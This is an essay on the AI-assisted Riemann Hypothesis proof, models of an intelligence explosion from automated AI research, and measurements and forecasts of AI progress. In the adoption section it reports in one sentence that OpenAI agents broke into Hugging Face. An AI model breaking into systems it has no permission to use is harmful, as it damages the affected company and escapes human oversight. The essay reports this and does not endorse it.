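1. Arithmetic. The chains, together with several other deep theories, give an upper limit for a certain sum over primes. The sum stays below *x*^(½+9ε), where ε can be as small as you like, for every *x* from some large number *Y* up to *Y*^(3/2), and there are such ranges as far out as you like.
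2. Analysis. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make the sum swing too widely for this limit. If its real part were 0.6, the swings would be of the order of *x*^0.6. For *x* = 10^20 that is 10^12, a hundred times the square root. So there is no such zero.
3. Reflection. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

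Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage; the second and third would not surprise a number theorist. The guide checks these later stages separately, with the upper limit as an explicit assumption, but does not explain in ordinary mathematical prose why the limit holds.

### A shorter proof and two unfinished explanations

Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed every check, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it.

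The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, the original would take about 16 years to read, and the new version less than a month. Most of the original length therefore came from the way Claude had written the proof, not from the difficulty of the Riemann Hypothesis.

However, fewer lines don't always make a proof easier to follow. Sernau also released an edition for readers, which is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the compact one. Even that edition is computer code, and someone could check every line without learning why the proof works, much as the clerk in the earlier example could work through Deep Blue's program without learning chess.

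Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has been trying to write the missing explanation, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His first draft, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. He derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but so far he has proved none of them outright. He relies on the Lean files for what is missing.

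A shorter attempt, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), appeared on 2 December and builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. Holtz gives a brief derivation that needs an average of a prime sum only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). She also restates the remaining arithmetic estimate more neatly, but doesn't derive the required bound.

In less than two weeks, mathematicians had turned the later stages into something a specialist could read in an afternoon, but they were still stuck on the arithmetic. The other two obstacles, length and unfamiliarity, could both account for that. The arithmetic stage makes up most of the proof's length, and it draws on theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, established subjects that few people know equally well. Alpöge himself says he lacks expertise in some of what the proof requires. This is an example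 of unfamiliarity because he could learn these subjects from colleagues and books.

It is harder to say whether the proof adds a new idea to these. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from an earlier AI proof of a weaker result. His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

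People may be able to understand each line but never see why the whole thing works, as someone who suspects closure might argue. But two weeks of partial failure is very weak evidence for that, especially as the explanations are still improving. There may also be no insight to miss. If the arithmetic holds only because thousands of separate calculations happen to fit together, Claude has done more of the work than we have but doesn't understand the whole any better.

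### Hundreds of manuscripts and one human draft

People can also fall behind because machines produce too many results, even if each is easy to follow. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematical manuscripts at once. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), counted 722 manuscripts, while the newsletter Understanding AI counted 706 significant results. The two may have been counting different things. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

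One expert who spent a week on each would need nearly fourteen years. But this kind of length is easier to deal with than a single enormous proof, because seven hundred experts could take one each and finish within a week or two, if that many have the time and the right background.

One of the results OpenAI announced that day was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zeros lie in the far right of the region where they could be, though they need not all lie on Riemann's line. The model wrote a 199-page explanation of the proof. Researchers complained that AI systems explain their arguments poorly, but they could still work through this one and recognised much of it. Keating said that people had toyed with many of the ideas but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

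He used the phrase "mental capacity" about a proof that he and others were already managing to analyze, so he was not necessarily conceding closure, though the phrase might sound that way. It is often much easier to follow a combination of ideas than to think of it, as when someone looks up the answer to a crossword clue.

An earlier discovery by Claude went even more smoothly. Anthropic says Claude had been asked to work on the Riemann Hypothesis, failed, and found a different result along the way. Alpöge and another mathematician at the company, Ralph Furman, studied the result and how it related to earlier work while a colleague produced the Lean proof with Claude, so people were working on an explanation and a formal check at the same time.

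Proofs by people can take just as long to understand. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft of his own proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without using AI. The draft is 900 pages long according to Understanding AI and 940 according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps. Masullo said that it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". By late November mathematicians were still reading it, nobody had verified it, and Datta was reporting gaps in the logic.

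At a page an hour, Masullo's draft would take someone more than five months of full-time work to read, but nobody would conclude from this that he has ideas beyond human conception. We shouldn't conclude that about Claude either just because its work takes a long time to read.

### Why checking is easier in mathematics

People could be sure that the answer to the Riemann Hypothesis was right long before they understood it. They would rarely have that advantage with other problems.

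In mathematics, you can state exactly what you want to prove before anyone has proved it, and a fairly simple program, called a kernel, can check each step of the proof. So you don't have to trust whoever wrote it, even if the writer was a deceptive machine.

Suppose a machine designs a drug for high blood pressure. Biologists cannot prove from axioms that it is safe, because safety depends on what happens in actual bodies. They can test it on 10,000 people for five years, but if it causes a fatal reaction in one person in 50,000, there is about an 80% chance that they will see no cases. Some claims in biology, such as a prediction of a protein's shape, are much quicker to test, but the test is still a measurement and can be wrong.

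Policy is even harder to check, because a government that changes its pension system can't also run the same country for thirty years without the change and compare the two. Voters may also disagree about whether the change was a success, for instance if it makes pensioners richer on average but leaves some of them poorer, so there is no agreed statement for a proof assistant to check. A proof assistant could check the machine's calculations in a model of the economy, but not whether the model resembles the economy.

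Failing to follow an argument has different consequences in different fields. Once a proof checker has verified a machine's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, number theorists can use the result and study the proof later. Officials have no such checker for the reasoning behind a pension reform. If they can't follow it, they must rely on the machine's track record, try the reform on a small scale, or reject it. They face the same choice when the reasoning is merely too long for them to read.

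### What would count as evidence of closure

None of these cases shows an idea that people can't grasp. Unless we say what such a case would look like, the claim that something is beyond all human minds is too easy to make and too hard to test.

We would need an idea that lets machines solve certain problems they fail to solve without it. It would have to be short enough to teach in an ordinary university course, to rule out length as the obstacle. Many able and motivated people would have to study it for years, with good teachers and any tools they liked, and still do no better on new problems than people who had never studied it. To rule out bad lessons, a machine that began without the idea, and had no more memory to work with than the students and their notebooks, would have to learn it from the same lessons.

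Schut and colleagues' experiment could be adapted for this purpose. Their method already identifies concepts that a weaker chess program can learn from examples. Researchers could teach many of these concepts to several hundred strong players, with a comparison group, and look for any that the program learns easily but no player learns. Deutsch might reply that the players lacked interest or background knowledge. That reply would be less convincing if the same players had learned dozens of other strange concepts in the same lessons.

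Formal proofs make a test possible in mathematics too. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki published a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers, in papers totaling more than 500 pages. Many number theorists could not follow it, and in 2018 two of them, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, argued that it had a serious gap. When experts can't understand a proof, it is often because the proof doesn't work. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean checks have almost ruled out that explanation. There would be real evidence of closure if, in twenty years, the arithmetic stage has a short, verified proof, machines regularly use its method to prove other theorems, and no mathematician can say where the method will work next. If someone is teaching the method to graduate students by then, this particular idea was only unfamiliar.

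Even a long run of successes of that kind would be weaker evidence about superintelligence than it seems. People invented chess and Go, and Riemann stated his hypothesis 167 years before anyone proved it. In each case the machine answered a question that people already understood. Wolpert's paramecium could not even ask the questions that interest us, so if there are ideas beyond human conception, we might expect to find them in the answers to questions nobody has thought to ask. A better test would be to let machines choose their own problems and see whether mathematicians can understand the problems and why a machine would choose them.

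## How fast could superintelligence emerge?

How long people have to understand a superintelligence, or to prepare for one, depends on how quickly AI improves once AI systems do most of the work of improving it. Mathematicians could study Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis at their own pace because it didn't change while they read it. Keeping up would be much harder if a better system appeared every few weeks with harder proofs.

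Some people expect superintelligence to arrive abruptly, because they think years of progress could fit into months. Others think scarce chips, slow experiments and cautious institutions will keep progress closer to its familiar pace. Both could be partly right, because software can improve much faster than hospitals or factories can adopt it.

### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that the abrupt arrival of superintelligence should be taken seriously. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and well-known academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

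Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems get better at AI research and so add to the workforce that does it. The larger workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it again. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved program almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to manufacture.

The AI workforce could number in the millions from the start. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow that this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that an expert-level system would need about as much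 computing power as today's systems.

Even two million copies, the low end of that range, comes close to Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence, which is outdoing in about a year what tens of thousands of experts achieve in ten. Fifty thousand experts would do 500,000 years of work in that decade, and two million copies could do as much in three months if they could divide up a problem without getting in each other's way. That is far from certain. If they can, a collective superintelligence could arrive abruptly even without a feedback loop, because a company that develops one expert-level system can run millions of copies of it.

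Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop:

- Diminishing returns: researchers find the easy ideas first, and a bigger workforce duplicates more of its own work.
- Compute and data: researchers need chips to test their ideas, and models need something to learn from.
- Tasks that are hard to automate: people would still have to do these at human speed.
- Processes that take time: a large training run can last three months or more, however clever the people or machines waiting for it.

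There is little evidence on most of these. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, compute is much less of an obstacle. Nobody has yet shown which is true. Training data may be a problem only in some fields. Models can practise programming by writing code and checking whether it works, but finding out whether a drug works means waiting for laboratory results.

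Tasks that are hard to automate could limit how much AI speeds up the work as a whole. If AI makes half of the work twelve times faster and doesn't change the other half, the whole job goes less than twice as fast.

### Diminishing returns

Researchers have estimated diminishing returns, but the estimates are not very good. Chan and colleagues use the returns to research effort, or r, to measure whether a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and fades if r is below 1.

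Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

To turn these estimates into a speed, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Once AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips.

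Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace, and the ninth takes about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now.

The calculation starts at the point where AI systems already do all of the research, and it does not estimate when that will happen. It assumes that r stays the same as the software improves and that chips, data and training times never slow progress. It also treats a more capable system as equivalent to proportionally more researchers, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. The estimates of r come from years in which companies were also buying far more computing power, so some of the progress counted as software improvement may have come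 from the additional chips.

Some omissions, however, make the calculation underestimate how fast progress could be. Most estimates of r ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. The calculation also starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of automated researchers begin work.

λ is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, but larger teams usually duplicate work, and Ord notes that the standard theory keeps λ at or below 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall just below the threshold and the loop would slowly fade. If β were also lower, so that r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would still happen but would take about 23 months. The 17-month figure is therefore best seen as an illustration of what could happen if r were about 1.4.

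### A growth equation with two outcomes

A simpler equation shows why small differences in returns matter so much:

dA/dt = kA^p

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. If p = 1, growth is exponential, and A takes ln *X* years to reach level *X*. For other values of p, it takes (*X*^(1−p) − 1)/(1 − p) years.

| Increase in A | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
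| 100 times | 18 years | 4.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,998 years | 13.8 years | 2.0 years |

The tenfold increase takes about three times as long in the slowest case as in the fastest, but the millionfold increase takes a thousand times as long. With p = 1.5, A goes to infinity after exactly two years, so it passes every later level in the last few weeks.

Ord calls this exponent r, but he defines it as 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values can otherwise differ a good deal. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, Ord's r is 1.2 and Chan and colleagues' is 2. For the average estimates above, both are about 1.39 because β is so close to 1.

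Since 1.39 is greater than 1, the curve behind the 17-month result also reaches infinity, about two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen. They point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence, that hardware speed is limited, and that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year.

### Generation time

Ord explains that the curve is misleading because the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain went straight back into research. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and start using a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

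Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1 and adds the square of its ability in each round. Its ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. If each round takes three months, this growth takes 15 months. Its ability never reaches infinity, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds can finish by any date. If ability grew continuously under the same rule, it would reach infinity after three months.

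Growth can be faster than any exponential without having a vertical asymptote. This cannot occur in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where every p above 1 makes A reach infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that continuous equations allow it only within a narrow range, such as dA/dt = A log A. But when improvement comes in rounds that can't get shorter than some minimum, it normally occurs if the gains grow quickly enough.

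Ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If the rounds instead take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, and so on (six months divided by the number of the round), they still shrink towards zero, but the total time grows without limit. The size of the gains matters much less. On the halving schedule, a system that added just 1 to its ability in each round would still reach infinity within the year.

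Ord doubts that the time each round of improvement takes could get anywhere near zero. Redesigning the software around a fixed model takes seconds, but the improvements soon run out. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. By the end of the 17 months that Chan and colleagues describe, software quality would be doubling every two weeks. If training runs still took three months, each would have to deliver six or seven doublings to keep up. Companies might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much improvement that could bring.

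Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would have several phases. Progress would speed up as automation shortened each round of improvement. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would continue exponentially, but at a much faster rate than before the explosion. It would finally level off as AI approached a limit, which might come from the starting design, the available data or the hardware, and could be well below the best possible intelligence.

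A minimum generation time is not very reassuring for anyone trying to prepare, because a system whose ability grows three-million-fold in 15 months would be hard to keep up with even though its curve has no asymptote. Ord similarly notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

Many of these models also leave out what people usually mean by superintelligence. Ord says that when A stands for efficiency, the models describe an explosion of labour, not intelligence, because in them a company runs ever more researchers of the same ability. That supports an abrupt arrival of collective superintelligence more than of a mind much better at thinking than ours, though Ord notes that the extra researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

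### Invention, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing new AI methods, turning those methods into useful applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt the applications. These steps happen at different speeds, and adoption is usually the slowest.

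Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electric motors did little for factory productivity because owners had just replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after owners rearranged their buildings around many small motors and trained workers to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the wider effects of AI to take decades too, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and rules require testing.

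This seems a good guide to how quickly most of the economy will change, but a weaker guide to how quickly superintelligence might appear, because the three speeds are nearly the same inside an AI company. A researcher who invents a better coding assistant can use it the same afternoon, without persuading another institution to adopt it. A capable system may also be able to affect the world without being adopted first. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody there had adopted them.

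Slow adoption of AI could hold back superintelligence in two ways. AI companies would have less money to buy chips if customers were slow to find uses for their products. A system may also need experience in hospitals, courts or factories to become good at the work done there. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, so a system that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre elsewhere would not meet it.

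### Feedback below the threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a different reason for expecting gradual progress, at least for now. They ask whether AI's contribution to AI research could sustain an acceleration if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing. In their model, this depends on multiplying three quantities:

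- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one and progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, the gains shrink and eventually stop.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They estimate from past data that the first quantity is about 1 and the third is about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if an extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

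The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, it would be about 4% per point.

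Feedback below the threshold can still make a big difference. A figure of 9% makes the product about 0.6, so an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.6, 0.36 and so on, for a total of about 2.5. In the long run, growth in chips and staff would therefore produce about 2.5 times as much progress as it would without the feedback. But if that growth stopped, progress would slow down.

The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers were finding those tools much more useful. So the model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

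Rapid AI progress might start and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before. Progress would speed up at first, then depend on the process that AI couldn't improve.

An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may become superb at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making code run faster, without improving nearly as much at choosing a research direction or running a business. For the acceleration to continue, only these narrow skills need to help improve AI. Mathematics might then see sudden breakthroughs while messier fields progress slowly, so most people would experience the change as gradual.

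### What AI researchers think

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

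They disagreed more about how it would happen. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at writing code, then takes over parts of the research and finally does all of it. Interviewees at leading AI companies mostly thought the path was fairly clear, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews, and compute came up as a possible limit in eleven. Fifteen people distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder to automate.

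People at AI companies tend to expect faster progress than academics do, perhaps because they have watched earlier objections fail and may have seen better systems than anyone outside. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take these jobs, and their employers have investors to impress. Academics face pressure too. One PhD student said that a researcher who raised the subject risked being called a crackpot.

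The study interviewed only 25 people, too few to show what most AI researchers believe. The interviewers invited 182, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to take part. The interviews also took place before AI companies handed over most of their programming to AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

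### The pace so far

The most widely cited measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Chan and colleagues note that time horizons doubled roughly every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024, though other estimates put the recent doubling time nearer four months.

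But the test is now too short for the best systems. The longest tasks in the version that Ord discusses take people 16 hours, and METR says that it can't be used to estimate longer horizons. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on coding continued exponentially, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful.

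Doubling times may also be less informative than they seem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system could appear to improve rapidly over the easier range while its underlying ability improved at a steady rate.

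Real work is messier than benchmark tests, and the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete in OpenAI's own work with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This record covers only four months at one company, but if Naam is right, forecasts that use task lengths on benchmarks to measure research ability will give too early a date for full automation.

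*AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses Epoch AI's index, which does not depend on task length. It found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Epoch's September 2026 analysis found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Both figures suggest that progress sped up once and then held steady, with no sign of the continuing acceleration that a strong feedback loop would produce.

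Anthropic, by contrast, says that the share of its AI research that Claude does under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models rated the work. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's published estimates of how much faster its AI was improving also rose, from at least 1.5 times in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7 times in a later one for the smaller model Haiku 5.5.

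METR examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence about the company as a whole.

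METR's figure may differ from Epoch's mainly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hasn't changed. Not being able to see unreleased models may become a common problem for outside observers. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected that companies would keep a model for their own use if it could do AI research, and only a fifth expected them to release it.

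METR's finding is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun to matter, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. A company whose feedback was below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold could still double its speed. The index may also overstate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident about that either.

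### Which measurements would help

AI companies could supply several of the missing numbers. To estimate the returns to research, outsiders need to know how quickly algorithms are improving and how much companies spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run these systems, and only uncertain figures for the computing power used to train models since 2024.

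An experiment could test whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop. A company could randomly assign some teams more AI researchers and others more computing power for experiments. If extra AI researchers achieved little without extra chips, better software alone would be unlikely to cause an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues say this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version in which managers estimate how much more they could do with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

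Generation times would be easier to collect. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long each round takes, particularly for a model's initial training and for the later training that rewards correct answers. If these times fell from months to weeks while each round still brought a large gain, an abrupt arrival of superintelligence would look more likely. If they stayed at three months, Chan and colleagues' fastest scenarios would be hard to achieve.

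Tests of judgement would show whether an acceleration was broad or narrow. Those who expect superintelligence to arrive abruptly should expect models to improve rapidly at choosing research questions and designing useful tests, not only at writing code. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. To measure how fast AI is being adopted, researchers would need to link the tasks firms give to AI with what those firms produce. Otherwise they might think a widely used tool was transformative when it had changed very little.

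Even good measurements might not settle the matter, because returns can change. Ord shows that observations over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how returns will change. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, progress would be accelerating, but the same pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity.

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be progress that kept speeding up while a company's staff and computing power stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies has been doubling or tripling each year and that the world's supply of AI chips has been more than tripling, so nobody has yet been able to observe how AI research would progress without this growth.

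## How well have people foreseen AI so far?

People have made dated predictions about AI for almost seventy years, and many of the dates have passed, so we can check those predictions against what happened. If AI were simply beyond forecasting, we would expect them to do no better than guesses. The results show how well people have foreseen the approach to Vinge's wall, which he placed at the arrival of superhuman minds. We can't learn from them what lies beyond it, and nobody can test a model of self-improvement against a finished intelligence explosion.

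In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 29 years after the deadline. The chess prediction was an error of date, because the ability arrived later than they expected. People make errors of order when they expect abilities in the wrong sequence, and errors of kind when they fail to foresee an ability at all. Errors of kind are harder to handle than errors of date, because people have no existing plan to speed up or delay.

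### Test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel called LEAP. The panel consists of 60 superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and more than 330 specialists in AI, economics and policy.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. Ability therefore rose less than the scores suggest,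 but the forecast was still far too low.

On 20 April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey asking how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In less than three weeks, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert had predicted for the end of the year.

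Skill at forecasting has not helped much in predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found in September 2025 that both superforecasters and subject experts underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions about AI and other risks from a 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025.

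A group of 421 people did better when the website AI Digest asked its readers, around the start of 2025, to predict the year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. They were nearly as close on a test of machine-learning research. They were too optimistic about fixing real software bugs (they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%) and much too pessimistic about cybersecurity competitions (they predicted 62% and the result was 82%), where many ignored the existing trend or thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

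These people followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030. Those who expected it later did just as well, so expecting it by 2030 doesn't explain the group's success.

A startling rise in test scores is a missed forecast only if somebody had predicted something else. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation put the best model at about 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. In September it gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, or 99.9% when the model used memory features that OpenAI had designed. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to the outlet QbitAI, although Epoch had corrected and shortened the problem set between those dates. Such rapid rises make long-range forecasting questions harder to write, since a test that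 becomes too easy within a year or so can't measure progress to 2030.

### The Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving another. Later press reports suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether smooth fluid motion can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution. It came within a few months of Hassabis's estimate, but from a different company.

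LEAP's members had been much more cautious. In August and September 2025 the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve one of these problems, or substantially help mathematicians solve one, by various dates. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which drew on 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, both groups' medians for 2030 were a little over 20%. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

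These figures look worse than they are because of the rules for resolving the questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. To count by the end of 2027, a proof had to be published by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore put the probability for 2027 at 2%, and he will probably score very well on that question even though an AI system produced a proof in 2026. If the institute takes seven years, as it did with the Poincaré conjecture, a proof published in 2026 won't count until 2033.

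The institute also has to decide whether OpenAI solved the right problem. Scientific American reports that the proof settles the problem as Clay worded it, but relies on an external force that is missing from the version many experts have in mind.

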